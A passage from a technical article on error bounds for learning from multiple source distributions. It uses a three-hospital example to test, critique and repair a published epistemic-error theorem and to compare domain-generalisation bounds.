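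With three hospitals, no predictor can guarantee even an error of 0.3. Any predictor must give at least one of the three outcomes a probability of ⅓ or less, since the probabilities add up to one. Some allowed target gives that same outcome a probability of 0.7, so the error there is at least 0.7 − ⅓ = 11/30. The pooled predictor's worst-case error is exactly 11/30, so it is the best possible. This is still a weak guarantee for a doctor, because the predictor can put the chance of a short stay at 33% when it is really 70%.

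### Between a half and one

The lowest worst-case error that any learner can guarantee is therefore ε plus somewhere between half the diameter and the full diameter, as long as the sources have enough probability to move.

Two equally likely sources give the lower rate. Their midpoint is half a diameter from each, so a learner that predicts the midpoint has a worst-case error of diameter/2 + ε, which matches the limit. Under other distances, larger collections can also have a point within half a diameter of every member. *Chebyshev centers and radius of the set of permutons* (2026) studies an infinite family of distributions over a square, where the distance between two distributions is their largest difference on any rectangle. The family has diameter ½, and some members are within ¼ of all the others.

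Rates close to one require many sources that differ in different ways. The extreme case has m tasks, each putting all its probability on a different outcome. Any two of them are at distance 1. The barycentre gives each outcome a probability of 1/m, so the radius is 1 − 1/m. No predictor can do better, because it must give some outcome a probability of 1/m or less. These tasks cannot move any farther from the barycentre, so in this case a positive ε does not raise the worst case.

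A milder version of the same arrangement leaves room for ε to have an effect. Suppose there are m hospitals and m outcomes. Each hospital spreads probability 0.6 evenly over all the outcomes and puts the remaining 0.4 on an outcome of its own. When m = 3, these are the three hospitals from the running example. The diameter is 0.4 in every row of the table, so at ε = 0.1 the general limits are always 0.3 and 0.5.

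| Number of hospitals | Radius | Best possible worst-case error, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| 3 | 0.267 | 0.367 |
| 10 | 0.360 | 0.460 |
| 100 | 0.396 | 0.496 |

The number of outcomes matters as well as the number of sources. With n outcomes, some predictor is always at a distance of at most (1 − 1/n) times the diameter from every source, however many sources there are. This follows from Helly's theorem. If every n sets in a finite collection of convex sets in n − 1 dimensions have a point in common, then all the sets do. Distributions over n outcomes have n − 1 free coordinates, and the predictors within that distance of a given source form a convex set. Any n of these sets contain the average of their n sources, so some predictor belongs to all the sets. With three outcomes the factor is ⅔, and the three hospitals reach it.

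Geometers study the same ratio for arbitrary points under the L1 distance, which is twice the total-variation distance. Li (2026) proved in *Upper bounds for Jung constants of $\ell_1^d$* that every bounded set in five dimensions has a centre whose distance from each point in the set is at most three quarters of the set's diameter. This bound does not carry over to predictors over five outcomes, because a predictor's probabilities must add up to one, while Li's centre can be any list of five numbers, including five zeros. For example, five tasks that are each certain of a different outcome have total-variation diameter 1, and every predictor is at least 4/5 from one of them.

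### What the diameter misses

A single unusual task can set the diameter. Suppose half of all source hospitals have hospital 1's distribution and half have hospital 2's. The diameter is 0.4, and the barycentre is 0.2 from each distribution. If instead 99% have hospital 1's distribution and 1% have hospital 2's, the diameter is still 0.4, even though a randomly chosen hospital almost certainly has hospital 1's distribution.

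The mean squared distance from the barycentre falls from 0.04 to about 0.0016, because the barycentre is now only 0.004 from the common kind of hospital, and the rare kind, at a distance of 0.396, has only 1% of the weight in the average. But at ε = 0.1, the pooled learner's worst-case error rises from 0.3 to 0.496, because the rare kind has almost no influence on the pooled data.

A learner could restore the worst case of 0.3 by giving both kinds of hospital equal weight, but its error at an ordinary hospital would then be 0.2 instead of 0.004. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely the target is to resemble the rare hospital, which the neighbourhood assumption doesn't specify. The triangle-inequality bound is also a poor guide here. The equally weighted predictor is 0.196 from the barycentre, and the bound includes this distance as lack of convergence. The total is 0.196 + 0.396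 + 0.1 = 0.692, more than twice the actual worst case.

Sloman and colleagues' main bound measures spread by variability. The probability of an event varies from one random task to another, and variability is the variance of that probability for the event where the variance is largest. Like the mean squared distance, variability is small when unusual tasks are rare. The two measures are equal with two kinds of hospital, but in general they are not. For the three equally likely hospitals, variability is about 0.036 and the mean squared distance is 0.071. They differ because variability uses one event for all the hospitals, whereas each distance uses the event on which that hospital differs most from the average.

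It helps to look at the overall spread and the outliers separately. *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) presents software that does this for health data. One measure summarises how widely the sources are dispersed, and another scores how far each source lies from the rest. The software uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, so its values cannot be used directly in the bounds above. But it can show whether a large spread comes from one hospital, perhaps because of how staff there code records. Dropping that hospital reduces the diameter, but any target that resembles it will then be farther from its nearest source. If coding is the only cause, correcting the records reduces the diameter without this drawback.

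### When more varied sources help

Adding a source can therefore change both terms of the bound. It may raise the diameter, and it may lower the ε the analyst needs by placing a source closer to the target. The next table covers a learner that pools its sources equally. The two targets are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), near hospital 1, and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), near hospital 3.

| Hospitals pooled | Diameter | Target near 1: distance to nearest source | Target near 1: error | Target near 3: distance to nearest source | Target near 3: error |
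|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.300 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.367 | 0.1 | 0.367 |

For the target near hospital 1, each addition makes the predictor worse. For the target near hospital 3, adding hospital 2 changes nothing, because hospital 2 is no closer to the target than hospital 1. Adding hospital 3 then helps a lot, because the nearest source is 0.4 closer and the diameter stays the same.

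The diameter bound improves only if ε falls by more than the diameter rises. This can never happen when a second source is added to a single one. If the second source is closer to the target by some amount, the triangle inequality puts the two sources at least that far apart, so the diameter rises by at least as much as ε falls. The second source may still reduce the error. If a learner that has only hospital 1 adds hospital 3, its error on the target near hospital 3 drops from 0.5 to 0.3, while diameter + ε stays at 0.5. The radius bound also drops to 0.3, because the radius is 0.2, half the diameter, and ε is 0.1. An analyst deciding whether to add a source should therefore use the radius where possible.

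Someone who knows roughly how far each source is from the target can do better still. By convexity, the error of a perfect pooling learner is at most the average distance from the target to the sources. For the target near hospital 1, those distances are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5, and their average equals the error, 0.367. Crammer, Kearns and Wortman (2008), in *Learning from Multiple Sources*, derived a bound of this kind for a learner that can borrow data from other sources. It contains an average of the sources' differences from the target, weighted by how many records each supplies, and a sampling term that shrinks as the total number of records grows. They recommend adding sources in order of closeness to the target for as long as the bound improves. In a simulation with 100 related classification problems, the learner borrowed only from close neighbours when a problem had plenty of its own data,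 and from much farther away when it had little.

Without such a ranking, it is hard to choose which source to add. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) considers a hospital in eICU, a collection of intensive-care records, that has used all its own training data and could add data from eleven other hospitals. Adding data from any one of them did not reliably improve predictions for the original hospital.

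Experiments in other fields suggest that variety is useful mainly when it covers the target. Myren, Parikh and Klein (2026), in *Meta-learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification*, created 243 tasks in which a model has to detect simulated earthquake signals in real noise, varying the type of earthquake and the structure of the ground. They held out 102 tasks for testing and trained on the rest, with methods designed to adapt to a new task from a few examples. Emphasising varied training tasks helped only when it favoured tasks similar to the test ones. They measured similarity by comparing the internal representations of trained models, so the result supports the direction of the trade-off but does not measure its size in total-variation terms. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning (2026)* found that a small amount of variety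 improved learning, while large amounts hindered it, in agents that had to learn from one new task distribution after another.

Widely varied source tasks can also help in a way that the averaging argument leaves out. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to infer a linear function from examples in the prompt. Each function corresponds to a direction in ten-dimensional space, and the training functions all lay within a certain angle of a central direction. When that angle was below about 120°, the models did well on functions from the training range and failed outside it. Above about 120°, they did well in every direction, including those not used in training. Noise in the examples raised the threshold to about 135°.

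These models had learned a general method for fitting linear functions rather than a compromise among the training functions. They could use it because the prompt contained up to 50 examples from the target, so the d/2 limit for learners without target data did not apply. On familiar functions with only a few examples in the prompt, however, models trained on a narrow range beat ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a line, while the broadly trained models roughly matched it.

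## What does the epistemic error bound of Sloman, Caprio and Kaski establish?

The triangle inequality bounds the error on every permitted target, so a single unusual hospital can determine the guarantee. A hospital network might accept a weaker guarantee, that the error will be small for most of the hospitals it admits. The main theorem of Sloman and colleagues states a guarantee of this kind, with variability in place of the radius or the diameter. Its proof contains a mistake, and the theorem is false in general when there are three or more outcomes, but a small change repairs it. The corollary for total-variation neighbourhoods is true but adds nothing to the triangle inequality.

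### The theorem and its terms

Theorem 1 states that, for any α above zero,

Pr(e ≥ α + B + C + D) ≤ variability of the target tasks / α².

Here e is the epistemic error, B is the approximation bias and C is the lack of convergence. The new term D is the extent of shift, the distance between the source barycentre and the target barycentre. A user picks α, and the theorem limits how often e reaches the error margin α + B + C + D.

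The only random quantity in this statement is the target task. The predictor is already fixed, so the guarantee allows for an unlucky draw of the hospital, whereas most guarantees in learning theory allow for an unlucky training sample.

The learner from the previous section, whose model cannot give a transfer a probability above 0.3, has B = 1/30 and C = 0.03 and predicts (0.38, 0.32, 0.30). Suppose the target is hospital 1 or hospital 2 with equal chance, while the sources are still all three hospitals. The target barycentre is then (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), and its distance from the source barycentre is D = 2/15, or about 0.13. The probability of a short stay is 0.6 at one target and 0.2 at the other, so its variance is 0.04, the largest of any event. With α = 0.4, the theorem limits the chance of an error of 0.60 or more to 0.04/0.16, or 25%. The learner's actual errors are 0.22 at hospital 1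 and 0.28 at hospital 2.

The bound is loose here partly because it shrinks slowly as α grows. Doubling α only cuts the maximum probability it allows to a quarter, and the bound rules nothing out until α exceeds the square root of the variability.

D compares averages, so it can be zero even when the targets have shifted. Suppose the target is equally likely to be (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) or (0.1, 0.7, 0.2). None of these is a source task, but their average is one third for each outcome, the same as the source barycentre, so D is zero and the shift appears only in the variability. If instead every target is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the variability is zero and D is 11/30. In both cases each target is 0.1 from its nearest source and 11/30 from the pooled data, but the targets all shift in the same direction only in the second case.

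### How the proof goes

The proof starts with one event, such as a short stay. Its probability varies from one target task to another, and the average of that probability is, by definition, the barycentre's probability for the event. Chebyshev's inequality, which the course notes *Probability inequalities* state for any random variable with a mean and a variance, limits how often such a quantity strays from its average:

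Pr(|Q(A) − average of Q(A)| ≥ α) ≤ variance of Q(A) / α².

Variability is the largest variance of any event, so it can replace the variance on the right-hand side of the inequality. This gives a single bound that holds for every event A.

The second step of the proof replaces the gap on event A with the largest gap over all events, which is the total-variation distance from the target task to the target barycentre, and leaves the right-hand side unchanged. In the 2025 version, Sloman and colleagues justify this by noting that the inequality holds for every event, including the one where the gap is largest.

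The last step applies the triangle inequality to a path from the predictor to the target task. The path goes through the best predictor in the model class (a distance of C), then the source barycentre (B), then the target barycentre (D). If the error is at least α + B + C + D, the distance from the target barycentre to the target task must be at least α. The second step supposedly bounds the probability of that, and the theorem follows.

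The 2026 version also assumes that, for every task, the possible gaps form a closed set, so that some event attains the largest gap. This assumption holds whenever there are finitely many outcomes, and without it the margin needs only an arbitrarily small extra constant.

### Shift as the learner sees it

Theorem 2 keeps the same right-hand side but allows a smaller margin. It replaces D by

D_learner = TV(best predictor in the class, target barycentre) − B.

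D_learner measures how much worse the best available predictor fits the targets than it fits the sources. By the triangle inequality, the distance from that predictor to the target barycentre is at most B + D, so D_learner is never larger than D.

In the example, the best predictor is (0.35, 0.35, 0.30), which is 0.10 from the target barycentre. D_learner is therefore 0.10 − 1/30, or about 0.07, which is roughly half of D. The model cannot predict many transfers, and this happens to suit targets that have few of them. For α = 0.4, the margin falls from 0.60 to 0.53.

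D_learner can be negative, when the restricted model fits the targets better than the sources. Sloman and colleagues give the example of a confounding variable, which influences the outcome alongside the factors of interest. A learner that models its effect can make large errors when the variable's value changes, while one that ignores it loses some accuracy on the sources but is barely affected by the change. A designer therefore wants a model class that fits the sources well (small B) and is insensitive to the coming shift (small D_learner), but these aims can conflict.

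The sum B + D_learner is the distance from the best predictor to the target barycentre, so Theorem 2 gets a smaller margin by measuring that distance directly instead of through the source barycentre. Leaving out the best predictor too would reduce the margin further, to α plus the distance from the actual predictor to the target barycentre. In the example that distance is 0.10, compared with 0.13 for B + C + D_learner. However, this tighter bound would no longer separate the causes of the error.

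### The passage from one event to all events

The mistake is in the second step of the proof. The event with the largest gap differs from task to task, so total-variation distance uses an event chosen after the task is drawn, but Chebyshev's inequality applies to an event chosen beforehand.

If the learner in the three-hospital example predicts the barycentre exactly, and the targets come from the same task distribution as the sources, then B, C and D are all zero. The table gives the gap between each hospital and the barycentre.

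| Task drawn | Gap on short stay | Gap on long stay | Gap on transfer | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 4/15 | 2/15 | 2/15 | 4/15 |
| Hospital 2 | 2/15 | 4/15 | 2/15 | 4/15 |
| Hospital 3 | 2/15 | 2/15 | 4/15 | 4/15 |
| Chance of a gap of at least 4/15 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The variance for each single outcome is ((4/15)² + (2/15)² + (2/15)²)/3 = 8/225. An event made of two outcomes has the same variance as the outcome it leaves out, so the variability is 8/225. At α = 4/15, the theorem's upper bound on the chance of an error of at least 4/15 is (8/225)/(16/225) = 1/2. But the learner's error is exactly 4/15 at every hospital, so the actual chance is 1.

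Chebyshev's inequality is correct for each column, where it bounds the probability of a large gap by 1/2 and the true probability is 1/3. But one of the three events always has the large gap, and which event it is varies.

The example meets the theorem's conditions. The closedness assumption holds because there are finitely many outcomes. Sloman and colleagues also require every event's probability to differ between target tasks. This requirement has to exclude the event that contains all outcomes and the empty event, since their probabilities are one and zero under every task. The probabilities of all other events differ between the hospitals.

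With more outcomes, the discrepancy can be arbitrarily large. Suppose there are N outcomes, with N even, and each task is uniform on half of them, with every half equally likely. The barycentre is then uniform on all N outcomes. Each task's half has probability 1 under that task and ½ under the barycentre, so a learner that predicts the barycentre has an error of ½ on every task.

To find the variability, consider an event with k outcomes. The number of these that fall in a random half follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without replacement. The variance of the event's probability is therefore (k/N)(1 − k/N)/(N − 1), which has a maximum of 1/(4(N − 1)) at k = N/2.

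| Number of outcomes N | Variability | Chance the theorem allows at α = ½ | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/12 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/36 | 1/9 | 1 |
| 100 | 1/396 | 1/99 | 1 |

When there are many outcomes, any event fixed in advance contains close to half of a random task's outcomes, so its probability hardly varies between tasks. The event that reveals the error is the task's own half of the outcomes, which can't be identified until the task is known. This could happen in practice wherever there are many rare outcomes and each location sees a different selection of them. Suppose there are 10,000 possible diagnoses and each clinic treats a different random 100 of them, equally often. The pooled prediction has an error of 0.99 at every clinic, but the variability is about 0.0025, so the theorem limits the chance of such an error to about 0.25%.

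*Moment inequalities for functions of independent random variables* distinguishes the strong variance, which is the average of the largest squared deviation, from the weak variance, which is the largest average squared deviation. The two are equal when there is only one event to consider. For a single random task, the weak variance is the variability and the strong variance is the mean squared total-variation distance from the barycentre. In the hospital example, the weak variance is 8/225 and the strong variance is 16/225.

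Correct theorems can use the weak variance, but they bound how far the largest deviation is from its own average, not the largest deviation itself. *A tail inequality for suprema of unbounded empirical processes* (2007) gives results of this kind for sums of independent variables, where the weak variance helps to set the bound and the average appears in the formula as a separate quantity. In the hospital example, the largest gap is always 4/15, so it always equals its average, and the whole error lies in the average that Theorem 1 leaves out. The event with the largest variance is also not always the most important one. *Approximation of integrals over asymptotic sets with applications to probability and statistics* constructs processes whose extreme values come from the points where the variance is smallest.

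The 2026 revision keeps the faulty step. The closedness assumption does not help, because it guarantees only an event for each task, and the step requires a single event that works for all tasks.

### Repairing the theorem

Theorem 1 is correct when there are only two outcomes, such as a patient having a transfer or not. The gap on one outcome then equals the gap on the other, so the same event has the largest gap for every task. The theorem also holds with more outcomes if there are only two possible target tasks. The barycentre lies between the two tasks, so they differ from it in opposite directions, and one event has the largest gap for both. The worked example gave a valid bound because its only targets were hospitals 1 and 2.

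The bound is also correct, for any number of outcomes, when applied to a single event chosen in advance. For example, a doctor may care only about the chance of a transfer. The probability that the predictor's error on that event reaches α + B + C + D is at most the event's variance divided by α². For a short list of events, the union bound implies that the probability of an error this large on at least one of them is at most the sum of their variances divided by α².

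A guarantee about epistemic error has to cover every event. For that, the repair is to apply Markov's inequality to the squared distance. Markov's inequality holds for any quantity that is never negative, and it limits the chance of reaching a given level to the average divided by that level. It gives

Pr(e ≥ α + B + C + D) ≤ mean squared distance / α²,

where the distance is from the target task to the target barycentre. The rest of the proof needs no change, and Theorem 2 can take the same right-hand side. In the hospital example, the mean squared distance is 16/225, so at α = 4/15 the permitted chance is 1, as it should be.

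The mean squared distance can be hard to calculate directly, but with m outcomes the variances of the single outcomes give an upper limit. Total-variation distance is half the sum of m absolute differences, and the square of a sum of m numbers is at most m times the sum of their squares. Averaging over tasks gives

mean squared distance ≤ (m/4) × sum of the variances of the single outcomes.

For the three hospitals, the limit is ¾ × 24/225 = 0.08, compared with a true value of about 0.071. For the tasks that are uniform on half of N outcomes, each outcome has variance 1/N², so the limit is (N/4) × (1/N) = ¼, which equals the true value.

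There is also a corrected version that keeps variability. Suppose m is even, and consider all the events that contain exactly half the outcomes. For any one task, the squared gap averaged over these events is m/(4(m − 1)) times the sum of the squared differences on single outcomes. The average variance of these events is therefore the same multiple of the summed variances. Variability is at least as large as this average, so the summed variances are at most 4(m − 1)/m times the variability. Substituting this into the previous limit gives

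mean squared distance ≤ (m − 1) × variability.

For odd m, events with (m − 1)/2 outcomes and a slightly sharper first inequality give the same factor. The original theorem therefore becomes correct if we multiply its right-hand side by m − 1, which is 1 when there are two outcomes. The factor must be at least 2 for the three hospitals and at least N − 1 for the half-uniform tasks, so no smaller factor would work for those numbers of outcomes.

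The factor makes variability a poor measure when the outcome can take many values, as the exact cost of a stay can. Grouping the values into a few classes reduces m, but the guarantee then covers only events defined by those classes. An analyst with records from many comparable hospitals can use distances instead. By convexity, the mean squared distance from the barycentre is at most the average squared distance between two hospitals drawn independently. For the three hospitals, this gives an upper bound of ⅔ × 0.16, or about 0.107.

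The repaired theorem is useful when unusual tasks are rare. Suppose again that 99% of hospitals have hospital 1's distribution and 1% have hospital 2's, among both sources and targets. The mean squared distance is about 0.0016, so the theorem guarantees that a learner that predicts the barycentre has an error of at least 0.2 at no more than 4% of hospitals. The true figure is 1%. The triangle inequality with ε = 0 guarantees only that the error never exceeds 0.396.

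### The corollary for neighbourhoods

Theorem 1 requires the variability of the target tasks, which someone with no target data does not know. Corollary 3 replaces it with properties of the sources and the neighbourhood size:

Pr(e ≥ α + B + C + D) ≤ (β/α²) × (source variance + (diameter + ε)²).

The source variance is measured for the event whose probability varies most among the target tasks. The factor β is the largest density of any task under the target task distribution, divided by the smallest density of any task under the source task distribution. With finitely many tasks, these densities are probabilities, so β is 1 if the three hospitals are equally likely as sources and as targets.

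The proof starts with the variance of an event's probability among the target tasks and rewrites the average over target tasks as a weighted average over source tasks. No weight exceeds β, so β multiplies the whole bound. This reweighting works only if the source task distribution gives a positive density to every possible target task, which conflicts with the purpose of a neighbourhood.

Next, the proof writes each deviation from the target average as a deviation from the source average plus the difference between the two averages. When this sum is squared, the cross term vanishes because deviations from the source average cancel over the source tasks. This leaves the source variance plus the squared difference between the averages, and that squared difference is at most D². D is at most diameter + ε because no possible target is farther than that from the source barycentre. Substituting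 the resulting bound into Theorem 1 gives the corollary.

Although Theorem 1 is false, the corollary is true. The factor β is at least 1 because both densities total one, so the largest target density cannot be below the smallest source density everywhere. The right-hand side is therefore at least (diameter + ε)²/α², which is below 1 only when α is greater than diameter + ε. For such an α, the triangle inequality keeps the error at or below B + C + diameter + ε, so the error can never reach the margin. For any smaller α, the corollary's bound on the probability is at least 1, which is no restriction.

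For example, suppose the three hospitals are both sources and targets, the learner is perfect, and ε = 0.1. At α = 0.6 the right-hand side is (0.036 + 0.25)/0.36, or 0.79, so the corollary allows up to a 79% chance of an error of at least 0.6, although the radius bound shows that the error is never above 0.37. Even at α = 1, the largest possible epistemic error, the corollary allows a chance of up to 29%.

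The variance calculation also doesn't need the squared term (diameter + ε)². The average squared deviation from a fixed number is smallest when that number is the mean, where it equals the variance. The target tasks' average squared deviation from the source average is therefore at least the target variance. Reweighting shows that this deviation is at most β times the source variance, so the target variance is too. But dropping the squared term to tighten the corollary would have made it false. With β = 1, it would again have permitted a chance of only 1/2 in the hospital example.

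A sound replacement follows from the same reweighting if we use distances throughout. Let r be the largest factor by which any task becomes more common among targets than among sources. Then

Pr(e ≥ α + B + C) ≤ r × (mean squared distance from source tasks to the source barycentre) / α².

The proof applies Markov's inequality to the squared distance from the target task to the source barycentre. Averaging over targets instead of sources can raise the mean of this squared distance by at most the factor r. D does not appear because the path no longer passes through the target barycentre.

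The factor r can be much smaller than β, which is the largest density of one task divided by the smallest density of a possibly different task. Suppose 1% of source hospitals and 2% of target hospitals have hospital 2's distribution, and the rest have hospital 1's. Then r = 2, but β = 0.98/0.01 = 98. The pooled learner has an error of 0.396 at hospitals with hospital 2's distribution. The replacement bounds the chance of this error at 2.02%, and the true chance is 2%. At α = 0.396, the right-hand side of Corollary 3 is above 100, even with ε close to zero.

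### The variant for close task distributions

Corollary 5 covers the alternative assumption, that the source and target task distributions are within ε of each other. The extent of shift D is then at most ε, because a target drawn from one task distribution differs from a source drawn from the other with probability at most ε under the best coupling. Sloman and colleagues use this in place of diameter + ε and obtain

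Pr(e ≥ α + B + C + D) ≤ (β/α²) × (source variance + ε²).

The three hospitals are a counterexample to this version, which lacks the term that protected Corollary 3. When the source and target task distributions are identical, the assumption holds for every ε. With ε = 0.1 and β = 1, the right-hand side at α = 4/15 is (8/225 + 0.01)/(16/225), or about 0.64. The learner's error is 4/15 at every hospital, so the true chance is still 1. As ε shrinks, the bound falls towards 1/2, so it is furthest below the true chance when there is no shift.

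Here a correct bound is simpler than the false one. "The error at this task is at least α + B + C" describes a set of tasks, and by the definition of total-variation distance the target task distribution can give this set at most ε more probability than the source task distribution does. Hence

Pr(e ≥ α + B + C) ≤ (mean squared distance from source tasks to the source barycentre) / α² + ε.

The new bound does not use β, so it still applies when the targets include tasks that could never have been sources. In the earlier case, the target has probability 0.9 of being one of the three hospitals and probability 0.1 of being a specialist unit that transfers every patient. The unit has zero probability as a source, so β is infinite and Corollary 5 does not apply. For a perfect pooling learner, the new bound at α = ½ is 0.28 + 0.1 = 0.38. Knowing the error at each hospital gives a tighter bound.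 None of the three has an error above 4/15, so the chance of a larger error is at most ε, or 10%. It is exactly 10%, because the specialist unit has an error of ⅔.

### The division into sources of error

The mistake affects only the probability on the right-hand side. The definition of epistemic error does not depend on that probability, and neither does the division of the margin into B, C and D, which follows from the triangle inequality. Sloman and colleagues also convert Theorem 1 into bounds on log loss, L1 distance and Hellinger distance. These bounds contain the same incorrect probability, and replacing variability with the mean squared distance corrects them too.

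Dividing the error this way helps with choices that a single figure would obscure. Choosing between a deep and a shallow network trades B against C, because the deep network can fit the pooled data more closely but needs more records to do so. Choosing between local and borrowed data trades C against D. Suppose the target is certain to be (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). A learner that uses only 30 local records has no shift, and its sampling error averages about 0.08. A learner with unlimited records from the three source hospitals has no sampling error, but its D is 11/30, or about 0.37. With only three outcomes, then, a few local records give a lower average error than any amount of borrowed data. With thousands of outcomes, 30 local records would leave most outcomes unobserved, and the borrowed data could give the lower error.

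A Bayesian learner holds a probability distribution over the model's parameter values, called the posterior once it has seen the data, and predicts by averaging over it. Sloman and colleagues prove that, for such a learner, C is at most the distance between the posterior and the parameter distribution that would give the best predictor. Suppose hospitals 1 and 2 are equally likely sources and the model has one parameter value for each, so the best weights are 0.5 and 0.5. If the posterior weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the two parameter distributions are 0.2 apart, but the predictors they produce are only 0.08 apart.

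This limit is uninformative in a common case. If the best predictor corresponds to a single value of a continuous parameter, and the posterior spreads its probability smoothly around that value, the distance between the two parameter distributions is 1, however narrow the posterior is. The margin then exceeds any possible error, even when the learner's predictions are almost perfect.

Adding B, C and D also assumes that the errors compound, when sometimes they cancel. Suppose a learner starts with the prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), perhaps from a clinician's guess, and this matches the target exactly, so its error is zero. Training on plenty of pooled data moves the prediction to the barycentre, where the error is 11/30. C falls from 11/30 to zero and D stays at 11/30, so B + C + D falls from 0.73 to 0.37 while the actual error rises from zero to 0.37. This is negative transfer, in which learning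 from the sources makes predictions for the target worse. Sloman and colleagues point out that their bounds can never predict it, because moving closer to the source data always reduces B + C. They connect negative transfer with the looseness of the bound. The bound is loosest when the direct path from predictor to target is much shorter than the path through the source barycentre, and in that case more source data is also likely to do harm.

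## How do other learning theories account for spread among sources?

Sloman and colleagues measure error as a distance between two distributions, whereas most other theories of learning from several sources bound an average loss, such as a classifier's error rate. This changes the role of spread because a fixed model's average loss is linear in the data distribution. For example, if a new hospital's patients are a mixture of the source hospitals' patients, a fixed classifier's error rate there is the average of its error rates at the sources, weighted by each source's share of the mixture.

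To cover these theories, suppose the three shares in the running example describe types of patient instead of outcomes, so that 60% of patients at hospital 1 are of type 1. The classifier takes each patient's type as input, and only type 1 needs a certain drug. All the distances stay the same. A classifier that prescribes the drug to everybody is wrong for 40% of patients at hospital 1, 80% at hospitals 2 and 3, and 67% at a hospital whose patients are an equal mix of the three.

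### Distance to the nearest mixture

Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Distribution Matching*, consider a learner with labelled data from several sources and none from the target. They measure differences with the H-divergence. If H is a set of classifiers that answer 0 or 1, then

d_H(P, Q) = 2 × max over h in H of |P(h = 1) − Q(h = 1)|.

The H-divergence formula is the total-variation formula multiplied by two and restricted to events that some classifier in H can pick out. If H contains every possible classifier, the H-divergence is twice the total-variation distance; otherwise it may be smaller. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*, a survey of the field by Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021), gives the reason for the restriction: total-variation distance tends to be very large and is hard to estimate from finite samples. An analyst can estimate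 the H-divergence by training a classifier to tell the two datasets apart.

The main theorem of Albuquerque and colleagues is

target error ≤ Σ πᵢRᵢ + γ + largest divergence between two sources + label mismatch.

Here γ is the divergence from the target to the nearest mixture of sources, where divergence is measured on the events on which two of the learner's classifiers disagree. πᵢ is the weight of source i in that mixture, and Rᵢ is the classifier's error at source i. The label mismatch is the average difference between the target's labelling rule and the weighted average of the sources' rules. The largest divergence between sources, which the paper calls ε, measures spread, and γ takes the place of the neighbourhood size.

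Every source is a mixture with all its weight on one hospital, so the nearest mixture is never farther from the target than the nearest source, and it can be much closer. The hospital that mixes the three sources equally has γ = 0, although its total-variation distance from each of them is 4/15.

If all hospitals share a labelling rule, the spread term is unnecessary. The proof begins by comparing the target with its nearest mixture, which already gives

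target error ≤ Σ πᵢRᵢ + γ.

The later steps replace γ with the average divergence from the target to the sources and bound that average by γ plus the spread. For the equal mixture, the shorter bound gives 0.67, the exact error of the classifier that prescribes to everybody. The published version adds the sources' largest H-divergence, 0.8, and so exceeds 1. The spread term can matter when labelling rules differ, because the theorem averages the rules with the same weights for every type of patient, even a type that only one hospital treats.

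Both versions also need an assumption that the theorem omits, namely that the learner's class contains the labelling rule. Suppose the only available classifier is the one that prescribes to everybody. No two classifiers can disagree, so every divergence is zero. With hospital 1 as the only source and hospital 2 as the target, the bound is 0.4, but the error is 0.8.

Albuquerque and colleagues used the bound to design a training method. Part of the network, the encoder, learns to turn raw data into features that help with classification but prevent other networks from identifying which source a record came from. They tested the method on recognising emotions from the brain signals of 15 people, treating each person as a task. When they chose the final model using only source data, accuracy on a new person was 55.8%, compared with 52.0% for ordinary training.

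They also trained on three of four image collections (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and tested on the fourth, this time using target data to choose the model. Average accuracy rose from 71.6% to 73.6%. Accuracy on photographs fell from 90.0% to 88.1%, and this was the only case where the method did not bring most of the sources closer together. These results do not show that the spread term belongs in the bound, because in most cases the method also brought the target closer to the sources, which would reduce γ.

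### When making sources look alike helps

The weights πᵢ depend on the target, so nobody can know them during training. Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang (2021), in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization*, instead fix weights φᵢ in advance, for example according to how many records each source supplies. Their bound is

target error ≤ λ + Σ φᵢRᵢ + ½ × divergence from the target to a reference set + ½ × largest divergence between two sources.

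The term λ supplies the missing assumption. Each source has a lowest total error that a single classifier in the class can achieve on that source and the target together, and λ is the weighted average of these errors. It is zero if the class contains a labelling rule that all the hospitals share.

With fixed weights, the spread term becomes necessary. The classifier that prescribes to everyone has an average error of 0.67 over the three hospitals, but its error at hospital 2 is 0.80. Knowing that the target is some mixture of the sources does not help if the average used the wrong weights.

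The reference set can also be larger than the set of mixtures. Sicilia and colleagues include any distribution whose weighted average divergence from the sources is at most the largest divergence between two sources. In the example, the hospital with shares (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) is not a mixture of the sources, but with equal weights its average total-variation distance from them is 0.367. This is below the diameter of 0.4, so the hospital is in the reference set and its bound is 0.67 + 0.40. If the set contained only mixtures, the bound would be 0.1 higher.

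Sicilia and colleagues mainly criticise training methods that make sources look alike. Such training reduces the spread, but it also shrinks the reference set, which may leave the target farther from it. They therefore add a step that keeps the sources varied during training, and they report that it improves performance. This danger is limited for total-variation distance, because applying the same encoder to two distributions never increases the distance between them. The target therefore cannot end up farther from the nearest mixture than it was in the raw data, although the distance can still grow between one training step and the next. Under the H-divergence, the distance can even exceed its value in the raw data, because a restricted class of classifiers may separate encoded data better than raw data.

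More seriously, the encoder may discard information the classifier needs. Merging patient types 2 and 3 makes hospitals 2 and 3 identical and adds no error, because neither type needs the drug. Merging all three types makes every hospital identical, but the classifier must then prescribe to everybody or to nobody, and prescribing to nobody is wrong for 60% of patients at hospital 1.

A better encoder cannot avoid this error. If hospitals 1 and 2 look identical after encoding, the classifier prescribes the drug to the same share of patients at both. The shares who need it are 0.6 and 0.2, so the two error rates add up to at least 0.4. Sicilia and colleagues cite a general lower bound of this kind, and in their own analysis they assume that λ stays small after encoding. Making sources look alike therefore helps when they differ in ways irrelevant to the label, but hurts when the label is more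 common at some sources than at others.

### Models that adapt to the new task

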